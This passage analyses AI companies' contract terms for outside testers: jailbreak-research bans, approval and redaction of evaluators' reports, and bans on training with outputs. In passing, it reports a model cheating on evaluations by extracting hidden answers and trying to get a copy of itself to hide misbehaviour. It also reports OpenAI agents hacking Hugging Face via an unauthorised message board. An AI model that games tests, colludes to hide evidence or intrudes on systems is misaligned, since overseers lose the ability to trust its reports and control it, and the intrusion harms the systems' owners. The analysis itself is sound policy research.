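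| Anthropic, commercial | As posted in November 2026 | No benchmarking ban; usage policy applies | No ban | Not needed | Business |
| OpenAI, former Business Terms | Since replaced | No benchmarking ban; usage policies apply | No ban | Not needed | Business |
| Google Cloud, AI previews | Undated | Allowed | Generated output may not go to third parties | Yes | Cloud customers |

Consumers of Grok have their own contract, the consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), also dated 27 October. Its rules on use do not mention benchmarks or performance information, but they refer consumers to the acceptable use policy, so consumers may not jailbreak Grok either. One badly drafted sentence in the contract requires permission to use the company's name, and perhaps even Grok's output, but it refers to the company's brand guidelines, so it probably concerns branding.

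### A comparison of five providers

Davidson and colleagues' study of AI companies' terms shows some of the other rules researchers face. They began with Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and listed each clause in a table. They then checked the terms of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek against the table, adding any clause that Anthropic's lacked, and grouped the clauses into 15 broad categories, such as child safety, fraud and misinformation. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7.

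These counts are a poor guide to how free a tester is. None of the categories covers benchmarking or publication, and Davidson and colleagues took most of them from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings. xAI had rules in the fewest categories, but its enterprise terms banned benchmarking tools five months before the team collected the documents and six months after.

All five companies had rules against "platform abuse", which often covered breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily people can breach those guardrails, whether or not the researchers called it red teaming. This agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found in 2024.

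Some of the other restrictions affect research unrelated to security. Except for medical or safety reasons, Anthropic barred customers from building systems that infer people's emotions, which could rule out some studies of sentiment. OpenAI required that it review and approve national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for applying. Rules against passing a chatbot off as a human could block psychology experiments that depend on briefly deceiving participants.

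Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modelled on academic licences for software and data, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. They read contracts and did not interview researchers, so their study cannot show how many projects the existing terms have stopped or how often the companies enforce them.

### One jailbreak rate under four contracts

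Suppose a research team writes 100 prompts for each of four products, all meant to elicit something the product's safeguards should block. For each product, 23 of the prompts happen to succeed. The team publishes a jailbreak success rate of 23% for each product without asking any of the companies first.

1. **Anthropic's commercial terms.** Publishing the figure breaches no publication ban. It does tell Anthropic that someone on the account tried to defeat the safeguards 100 times, and Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the usage policy. The team's risk comes from the testing, but publication is what draws attention to it.
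2. **Cognition's enterprise agreement.** Publishing the figure is a breach in itself, however the team obtained it, if a jailbreak rate counts as performance information. The team could have shown the figure privately to another Devin customer without breaking this particular rule. With a website account, it would have faced no publication ban.
3. **SpaceXSI's enterprise agreement.** The team breaches the acceptable use policy with its first prompt, and probably breaches the confidentiality clause when it publishes. It would have needed written consent for the test and written approval for the disclosure. Permission for the first would not necessarily include the second.
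4. **Luma AI's standard terms.** The prompts are arguably a "vulnerability test", and sending them by program would break another rule. Publication is a further breach. The terms have no procedure for consent, and Luma AI can suspend the account at once.

If the team drops the jailbreak prompts and measures how often each product makes mistakes on ordinary requests, Anthropic's contract allows it to publish the results. SpaceXSI's customers are now allowed to run that test too, though the confidentiality clause could still prevent them from publishing the results. The team would still breach the Cognition and Luma AI contracts, because both bans cover an ordinary error rate more clearly than a jailbreak rate.

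## Company approval before invited testers may publish

Invited testers sign a separate contract, which can give the company more control over their findings than its ordinary terms do. OpenAI's invited testers, for example, need the company's written approval before they publish.

OpenAI made the wording of this rule public on 19 November 2025, when it published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so an individual tester's contract may differ. Two of the three passages refer to the tester as a "Supplier", a term used in contracts for services. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of what they find, though some decline. The third passage refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party". The passages probably come from different contracts, and they differ on how much a tester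 may publish without asking for approval.

### What a supplier must keep secret

Under the supplier terms, confidential information has three parts:

1. Any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that OpenAI discloses to the supplier, or that the supplier gets access to while doing the work.
2. The supplier's own work product, which would normally include its scores, its transcripts and its report.
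3. The terms of the agreement.

The second item is the most restrictive. If the medical team from the earlier example tested an unreleased chatbot under these terms, the doctors' grades would be confidential as soon as they wrote them down. The supplier terms exempt information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. None of these exceptions would cover a new finding unless another person published it first.

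Because the agreement is confidential, a supplier could not tell its readers exactly what OpenAI could veto. OpenAI has partly solved this problem by publishing the excerpts, which anyone can now quote.

A separate clause on research publications lets the supplier use its work in research, academic publications and teaching. The supplier either keeps this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work under some agreements. The use must not be commercial, and it must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written agreement. The supplier must also submit the work to OpenAI and get its written approval before "any publication or disclosure", which includes a private warning to a hospital.

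The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and lists no grounds for refusal. In the accompanying post, OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those purposes. If OpenAI refused approval because a conclusion was embarrassing, it would contradict its post without clearly breaching the clause. A tester might argue that the general duty of good faith in contract law rules out such a refusal, but settling the question would take a lawsuit or arbitration.

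### How a finding's status changes on release day

The publication clause also treats OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" as confidential, along with their outputs and anything a supplier creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the supplier's proposed publication date, regardless of when the supplier tested it.

Suppose the medical team tests a snapshot (a saved version of the model) on 1 June and finds 30 dangerous answers out of 500. OpenAI releases the same snapshot on 1 July. From that day, the answers and the count no longer come from a non-public model, although the finding has not changed.

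The team still needs approval to publish after the model is released. The team's count is still the supplier's work product, which the general confidentiality clause protects whether or not the model is public. The publication clause also requires approval for every publication, including one about a released model. The team could reply that this reading leaves the definition of a non-public model with very little effect, but the approval requirement is hard to read any other way.

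The researcher terms are less restrictive. Information in a noncommercial research or academic publication is exempt from the duty of secrecy if OpenAI approved it in writing, or if it results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Under the second condition, the medical team could publish its count from 1 July without asking for approval. The terms also allow disclosures required by a law or court order, as long as the tester tries to limit them.

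Other information stops being confidential after two years, unless it is a trade secret. The two years run from "disclosure", which is easy to date if OpenAI hands over a document. It is less clear when OpenAI disclosed a failure rate that the tester calculated itself. The best guess is probably the day the tester first got access to the model.

Both sets of terms treat each version of a model separately. This matters because OpenAI gives testers early checkpoints, some of which it never releases, and gives some testers "helpful-only" models, which will answer any request, even a harmful one. Findings about these versions can show most clearly what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but they may stay confidential long after the product is on sale.

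| Finding | Before release | After release, supplier terms | After release, researcher terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the snapshot that OpenAI releases | Confidential unless OpenAI approves | Still needs written approval | The tester may publish in noncommercial research |
| Failure rate of an earlier checkpoint that stays private | Confidential unless OpenAI approves | Confidential unless OpenAI approves | Confidential for two years, or longer for a trade secret, unless OpenAI approves |
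| Answers from a helpful-only version | Confidential unless OpenAI approves | Confidential unless OpenAI approves | Confidential for two years, or longer for a trade secret, unless OpenAI approves |

### METR's reports on three OpenAI models

The fullest public account of how OpenAI uses these powers comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to their models and free usage. METR published reports on GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025 and on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI published its contract excerpts on the same day as the November report.

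All three contain a "note on independence". In the notes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the post. In a footnote, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not approve or reject conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

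According to the same footnote, OpenAI could legally have blocked METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that it can freely publish the parts that depended only on access that is now public, which seems closer to the researcher terms than to the supplier terms.

After the GPT-5 report appeared, Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed on the forum LessWrong what METR had redacted:

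- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August

Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. However, they limited how much of METR's reasoning outsiders could check. The checklist was a set of questions for OpenAI, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers had to trust both OpenAI's answers and METR's interpretation of them.

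The November report shows the difficulty more clearly. METR set out to estimate an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It measured capability by "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It chose a limit of 20 hours, partly by assuming that OpenAI might have had similar models in internal use 60 days before release. OpenAI then shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the limit, but METR's table of OpenAI's assurances records only that the company "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". METR summarizes the other assurances and states that it verified none of them independently.

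METR based its finding that the risk was low partly on this material, so the contract let OpenAI block a central conclusion of the report.

OpenAI did not use its approval power to delay publication for long. METR first got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November.

OpenAI also did not keep all the bad news out of the June 2026 report. METR wrote that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR also disclosed incidents that OpenAI had told it about,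 including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

The publication of these unflattering findings supports METR's account of the informal understanding. But METR's overall judgement in all three reports was favourable to OpenAI. It thought GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk in the areas it examined, and it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A harder test would come if METR concluded from confidential evidence that OpenAI should not release a model.

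A finding that had to wait for the two-year limit in the researcher terms would probably describe a model that few people still used. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Ten months later, its standard method gave an estimate roughly five times as long for GPT-5.6 Sol, though with a wide margin of error.

### A report that OpenAI is said to have reshaped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, over several days, coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions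 beyond what the post explicitly noted.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters reporting, OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said that the main conclusions stayed the same. This account is second-hand, and the public has no draft to check it against. If it is right, OpenAI's review went further than the one METR had described two months earlier, when METR reported no changes to tone. Emphasis is not a trade secret, and it affects how worried readers will be, since a serious finding makes much less impression in the twelfth paragraph than in the first.

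Organisations other than METR have also published after such a review. OpenAI lists Apollo Research's report on OpenAI's o1 model and the security company Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as further examples.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked AI companies how they handle outside testing before release. The institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, uses the answers to help a panel of experts grade the companies on safety. One question listed publication arrangements and asked companies to select all that had applied. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered as follows:

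| Arrangement | OpenAI | Zhipu AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out | Selected, for tests they run independently on the released model | Selected |
| Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | Selected, for the period before release | Selected |
| The company commits in advance to reprint an independent report without redactions | Not selected | Selected |
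| The company publishes the report after review and possible redaction | Selected, and OpenAI has the final say over its system cards | Selected |
| The company writes its own summary of the findings | Selected, for some cases | Not selected |
| Findings remain internal | Not selected | Not selected |

A system card is a company's description of a model and the tests it has undergone. OpenAI told the institute that it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

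Zhipu AI's answers look more open, but they may describe plans rather than existing arrangements. When the institute asked which organisations had tested its model, the company said it "intend[s]" to share the model with certain independent organisations, which it preferred not to name. Without their names, outsiders cannot ask these organisations whether they were free to publish. xAI said it had not commissioned any such testing before release, so it had no publication arrangements to report.

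In a survey answer that supplements its contract excerpts, OpenAI told the institute that results from "the red teaming period" require prior approval, but that evaluators who test the deployed model independently are free to publish. Under this answer, the need for approval depends on the circumstances of the test, whereas under the researcher terms it depends only on which version produced the result. The medical team could therefore publish its June count without approval from 1 July under the researcher terms, but would still need approval under the survey answer.

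An invited team could avoid the approval requirement by repeating its test through an ordinary account after the model's release. The ordinary terms of service would then apply, including the rule against bypassing safeguards. The team would also lose any special access to the model's reasoning or to a version with fewer safeguards, so it could not reproduce every finding.

For the winter edition of the survey, the institute asked Anthropic who had tested its model. The company referred the institute to its system cards and an online "transparency hub".

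### How Anthropic's terms changed

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risks of its own models. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report after seeing both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it criticised several of the supporting arguments and mentioned some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its alignment assessment.

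METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, but METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. This is stronger evidence of an evaluator's freedom than the OpenAI reports provide, because METR publicly rejected the company's own safety argument.

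The companies' public statements about independence have not always matched their negotiating positions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had shifted in some of its talks by 8 October.

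Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is a narrower power than the one in its 2025 excerpts, which require approval for the whole work, or the one METR described in June 2026, when OpenAI "required review and approval of this post". OpenAI may have changed its terms since, or it may have been describing how it uses a broader right.

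On 15 October Anthropic announced a system with three levels of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the lowest level as narrow investigations that need Anthropic's approval before publication. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. METR, the only organisation at the top level, has similar publication rights. Six of its employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

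Anthropic says it can require redactions from METR only in narrow categories it defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio an incentive to please Anthropic, which must approve its review and will then decide whether to move it to a higher level.

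### Bounties and early-access programmes

Approval and secrecy rules also cover individuals who take part in company programmes such as bug bounties. In 2025 OpenAI ran them for the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten of its biology and chemistry test questions. Participants had to accept an NDA that covered their prompts, the model's responses, their findings and all communications, so even a winner needed OpenAI's permission to announce that the safeguards had failed.

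Artists protested against a similar restriction in November 2024. OpenAI had given several hundred of them early access to Sora, its then-unreleased video generator. A group of them put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI had to approve every output before an artist could share it, and that the programme was more about publicity than about creative expression and criticism. OpenAI suspended access within hours and said that the artists were taking part voluntarily, with no obligation to give feedback or use Sora.

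The artists' clips would have shown the public how well Sora worked, even though the artists were not running formal evaluations. OpenAI had some reason to check for harmful videos, but approving clips one at a time also allowed it to release the impressive ones and hold back the failures.

### How far the reasons justify a veto

Companies give several reasons for reviewing what invited testers publish, and some of these clearly justify redacting particular passages. A veto needs a stronger justification because it can stop an entire report, including passages that reveal nothing secret.

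METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. A tester may not recognise every trade secret, so the company needs to see the draft. It can then remove the secrets and leave the rest.

Reuters' sources said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. A veto over reports would not prevent this, because an evaluator could pass on the information without publishing anything. Internal controls are more relevant. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and restricts information about non-public models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Anthropic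 also withholds its models' architecture from that team by default, because the team's evaluators may also work for other companies.

Confidential information is harder to protect when it is also evidence of a risk. On 5 November 2026, METR published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. A newsletter post by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

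Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

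His argument may justify even heavy redaction, but not a veto. METR could still publish its main estimate and tell readers that important evidence was missing, whereas a veto would have let Anthropic block both. The only secret that redaction cannot protect is the existence of an unannounced model, since any report about the model would reveal it. Delaying the report until the model's release would solve that problem.

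A report can tell the public that a system has weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A report can also state that 23 of 100 jailbreak prompts worked without printing the prompts. If even the number might encourage attackers, the company can ask for time to fix the flaw.

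Biology is the most difficult case, because a flaw may take a long time to fix and someone could use it to cause great harm. These risks support a long delay and strict redaction, but not a permanent ban on saying that a test took place and that the safeguards failed, unless the company can explain how disclosing this would help an attacker. The bounty NDA does not distinguish between disclosing that the safeguards failed and disclosing how.

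Companies can sometimes catch factual errors because they know things that a tester cannot find out. On 12 November 2025, while METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it learned that the version it had received might contain a bug that affected the results, so it collected new data for its report. Without that warning, METR might have published a wrong measurement in good faith.

Database vendors made much the same argument for the DeWitt clause, and it is stronger for unreleased AI models. Outsiders can rerun a disputed database benchmark, but only the company and its invited testers can rerun a test on a non-public model, so a mistaken result may stand until release or longer. But the company is a poor judge of whether a criticism of its own product is mistaken. It can get most errors fixed by commenting on a draft, and it can publish a reply if the tester disagrees. For its *Frontier Risk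 Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent companies a draft as notice, not for approval, and made minor corrections based on their comments.

Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with it. New evaluators will probably make more mistakes and may be worse at spotting confidential material. These problems call for a longer review, but they don't explain why Anthropic should be able to stop a report after the evaluator has corrected the mistakes and removed the confidential material.

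A company may give testers less access if it cannot control what they publish. METR's experience gives this argument some support. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. METR got that access under a contract that required OpenAI's approval to publish. METR was also "very supportive" of trying out such arrangements without the extra friction of formal oversight. A deep evaluation that the company could block may well tell the public more than a shallow one that it could not.

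Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can give outside testers deep access without being able to veto what they publish. METR's embedded team has its deepest access under these terms. However, Anthropic kept the power to redact, and METR had already reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year. A company might reasonably hesitate to offer the same terms to testers it hasn't worked with.

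## Bans on training other models with a system's outputs

AI companies usually let customers own a model's responses but restrict how customers can use them, especially for training other AI models. A tester who accepts such a restriction can still publish a score, but may not be able to release the data and tools that other people need to check it.

### Distillation and why companies restrict it

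Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the responses, and trains a weaker model (the student) to respond to the same prompts in the same way. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights or training data.

Copying a model by training on its outputs can cost far less than building one. If each response cost one cent, a million would cost $10,000. The original model's developer had to pay for the research, the computing and the people who rated early versions.

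Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives commercial and safety reasons for its restriction. Customers who train competing models on Claude's responses are using Anthropic's investment to compete with it. These models also lack Claude's safety measures, and Anthropic cannot see how people use them. The safety concern is reasonable, since a model trained on Claude's responses could learn its chemistry skills without learning when to refuse a request.

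However, Anthropic's restriction matches competitive concerns more closely than safety concerns. It allows customers to train tools that summarise or classify text, without requiring them to add safeguards. Such tools are probably less dangerous than a general chatbot, though, so a rule based purely on safety might allow many of the same uses.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies of training models on Claude without permission, according to a headline listed in minimaxir's *Anthropic Cuts Off OpenAI's Access to Claude Over Terms Violation*. Such developers are a much bigger commercial threat to Anthropic than a university team evaluating Claude. But Anthropic may struggle to tell them apart, because both use programs to send thousands of prompts and save the responses, and it usually cannot see what they do with the responses afterwards.

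### From narrow clauses to broad ones

OpenAI and Google have the narrowest restrictions. OpenAI's May 2025 clause covers only models that compete with its products and services. The US government edition of OpenAI's agreement, approved on 30 April 2026, has the same clause. Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it.

OpenAI makes an exception for classifiers that the customer does not distribute. It also lets customers use outputs to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples. Both exceptions already appeared in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the current agreement replaced.

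The exception for classifiers matters only for those that compete with OpenAI, because the ban does not cover the others. By including the exception, OpenAI implies that some classifiers do compete with it.

Anthropic's customers may not access Claude to build a competing product, service or model without Anthropic's approval, or support anyone else's attempt to do so. This could cover a company that uses Claude to write the code for a rival coding assistant, even if the company never trains a model on Claude's responses.

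Anthropic's clause restricts why a customer may access Claude, while OpenAI's restricts what a customer may do with the outputs. A team that collected Claude's responses for a test and decided a year later to train a model on them could argue that it never accessed Claude to build anything. Anthropic would probably disagree, because its help article describes the clause as a restriction on how outputs are used.

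SpaceXSI's enterprise terms of 27 October 2026 go further, barring customers from using any output to train any AI system, even one that doesn't compete with Grok, unless their order form allows it. A hospital without that permission would breach the terms if it used Grok's answers to train a program for sorting its email.

SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy, which also covers consumers, has a different rule. Since at least 14 August 2026, it has barred people from using Grok or its outputs to develop, or help anyone develop, "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI". The rule covers both direct and indirect competition. It is unclear whether "that compete" applies to the models or only to the products and services. If it doesn't apply to the models, the policy bans using Grok or its outputs to develop any machine learning model. The policy separately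 bans distilling outputs.

The wording about helping others could affect evaluators who don't train any models. Suppose a team tests Grok and ChatGPT with the same prompts and gives OpenAI the full transcripts so that it can fix ChatGPT's mistakes. SpaceXSI could argue that the team used Grok's outputs to help a competitor develop its model. The company's earlier enterprise terms, from when it was still called xAI, had a related rule that barred customers from using its services to help develop any similar or competitive product.

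Luma AI has the broadest clause. Customers may not use its services or outputs, directly or indirectly, to "create, test, train, or otherwise develop" any AI model. The word "test" creates a risk even for researchers who have finished training. For example, a laboratory that runs 200 Luma AI clips through its detector for AI-generated video, to see whether it recognises them, is using outputs to test a model. The laboratory could argue that "otherwise develop" limits the ban to testing during development, and that it was only measuring a finished tool. But Luma AI can suspend a customer immediately for breaking this rule, so the laboratory might lose its account before anyone considered the argument.

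Luma AI's contract allows the company to do much of what it forbids customers to do. The company may use customers' outputs to create, test, improve and train its own models, even if the customers pay for the service.

### Evaluation work that involves training

Training is useful in several kinds of evaluation research, and the restrictions affect each of them differently.

A judge model scores other models' responses. A team trains it to predict the grades that people gave a set of responses, and it can then grade far more responses than those people could. It does not need to answer the original questions well, so it will rarely substitute for the chatbot it grades.

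Researchers can train a detector of unsafe answers in much the same way, but the detector runs inside a live product and blocks or flags responses before they reach users. This makes it more likely to compete with something the AI company sells. Training it also requires examples of unsafe answers, and a team may have to break a separate rule against bypassing safeguards to get enough of them.

A stand-in model is the closest of these to ordinary distillation. Outsiders cannot examine the inner workings of a closed model, so researchers might train an open one to imitate it, study the imitation, and then check whether their findings hold for the original. A good general imitation would be a competing chatbot, which even the narrow clauses forbid. OpenAI also counts "model extraction or stealing attacks" as banned reverse engineering, and Anthropic forbids customers from duplicating its services.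 Researchers would have a better case if their stand-in only predicted whether the original would refuse a request, because such a model is closer to a classifier.

Some teams release a dataset of responses for others to use but don't train a model themselves. Whether this is a breach depends mostly on the contract's rules about third parties. OpenAI's clause restricts the customer and the people who use its account. Anthropic's customers may not support someone else's attempt to build a competing product. SpaceXSI's enterprise customers may not "permit any third party" to train on outputs, and publishing the data under an open licence arguably gives that permission.

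A rival that downloads a public dataset has usually not agreed to the AI company's terms for that data. The ban on training may therefore stop a careful university from publishing a dataset but do little to keep a rival from training on it.

### A judge trained on 10,000 responses

Suppose the medical team from the earlier example wants to test every new version of the chatbot. Its two doctors cannot keep grading by hand, so the team decides to build a judge:

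1. The team collects 10,000 responses to medical questions.
2. Both doctors label every response as safe or dangerous. At three minutes each, this takes each doctor 500 hours.
3. The team fine-tunes a downloadable model on the responses and labels until it can predict the doctors' verdicts on responses it has not seen.
4. The team tries to release the judge and the labelled responses so that others can check its work.

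The table shows how each company's output restriction would affect the team if all the responses came from that company. For Luma AI, the responses would be 10,000 video clips about first aid.

| Source of the responses | Training the judge for private use | Releasing the judge | Releasing the 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed | In breach if the judge competes with OpenAI | Not directly restricted |
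| Google, Gemini API | Allowed unless the judge competes | Same condition | Not directly restricted |
| Anthropic | Allowed unless the judge competes | Same condition | In breach if it supports someone's attempt to build a competitor |
| SpaceXSI, enterprise | In breach unless the order form allows it | Already in breach | In breach if the team permits others to train on them |
| Luma AI | In breach | Already in breach | In breach if the team permits others to train or test on them |

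If the team trains its judge on OpenAI's responses, it stays within the terms as long as it keeps the judge in its own laboratory. If it releases the judge, it loses the exception for classifiers and has to argue that the judge does not compete with OpenAI. This is a good argument, because a model that only labels responses "safe" or "dangerous" cannot replace ChatGPT. OpenAI's best reply would be that it also offers tools for grading or filtering text. The team could avoid the question by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's own models as the judge, but it would then have no weights to share with other researchers.

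If the team trained the judge on Claude's responses, it can probably release the judge too. Anthropic lists content categorisation systems among the models that customers may train, and the list includes no requirement to keep them private. The case for release would be weaker if the judge also wrote long explanations of its verdicts, because Anthropic prohibits using its outputs to train models designed for open-ended text generation.

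Anthropic's article also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", meaning the answers that a model learns to produce. The medical team does not do this, because its judge learns to produce the doctors' labels. If the team asked Claude to label the responses instead, Claude's labels would become the targets. Read literally, the rule would ban even a simple sentiment classifier trained on Claude's labels, but the article permits sentiment tools, so the prohibition probably applies only to competing models.

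Under the enterprise terms, the team is in breach as soon as it starts training the judge on Grok's responses, even if nobody outside the laboratory ever uses the judge. Only an order form that expressly permits training would avoid the breach, and a small university group may not be able to negotiate one.

A mixed dataset is subject to the strictest of the contracts. If 9,000 responses came from ChatGPT and 1,000 from Grok, training a judge on all of them would breach SpaceXSI's terms. The team could leave out the Grok responses, but the judge might then grade Grok, the system with the strictest terms, less accurately than the others.

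The consequences of a breach also vary. OpenAI's 2025 agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits but allows them for breaches of its listed restrictions, including the one on outputs, though the general cap on damages still applies. OpenAI may suspend an ordinary customer for any breach, but under the government edition it may suspend service only to comply with the law or deal with a security emergency. A federal laboratory that trained a competing judge model would therefore be less likely to lose access than an ordinary customer.

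### Publishing a score that nobody can check

If the judge finds that the latest version of the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 6% of the team's questions, none of these output restrictions forbids the team from publishing that figure. Other terms in the same contract, such as Luma AI's publication ban, may forbid it.

If the team can release neither the responses nor the judge, a reader who doubts the 6% cannot look at the responses, have other doctors grade them, or run the judge on a new set. Another group would have to collect its own responses and pay for hundreds of hours of doctors' time. Its responses would also be different, since chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer twice and the company might have withdrawn the version the team tested.

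The team can still release its questions, grading instructions, code and the doctors' labels. It can probably also publish some of the dangerous answers as evidence, because quoting a response does not train a model. Readers could then catch an obvious mistake, such as a label that two other doctors would reject, but they could not test how accurate the judge is across all 10,000 responses.

A licence that forbids training would let the team share the full set of responses with less risk of breaching SpaceXSI's terms. Other doctors could then regrade the responses, but another laboratory could not use them to train a better judge.

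### Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI

Anthropic has used its restriction against a direct competitor. On 1 August 2025, it announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this a direct violation of the terms of service.

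Crouse summarises OpenAI's defence as "testing, not training". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, said evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude*, she respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing because OpenAI's API remained available to Anthropic.

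Wired reported that OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, the comparisons covered coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. Some of this was plainly safety testing, but finding where a rival writes better code also shows a developer what to improve in its own product.

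Anthropic's clause bars customers from accessing Claude to build a competing product, whatever the method. Anthropic therefore did not need to show that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's responses, and Nulty's quoted statement does not accuse OpenAI of that. On the broadest reading, the clause would forbid any developer to benchmark Claude while working on a rival model. But Nulty said Anthropic would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which he called standard practice.

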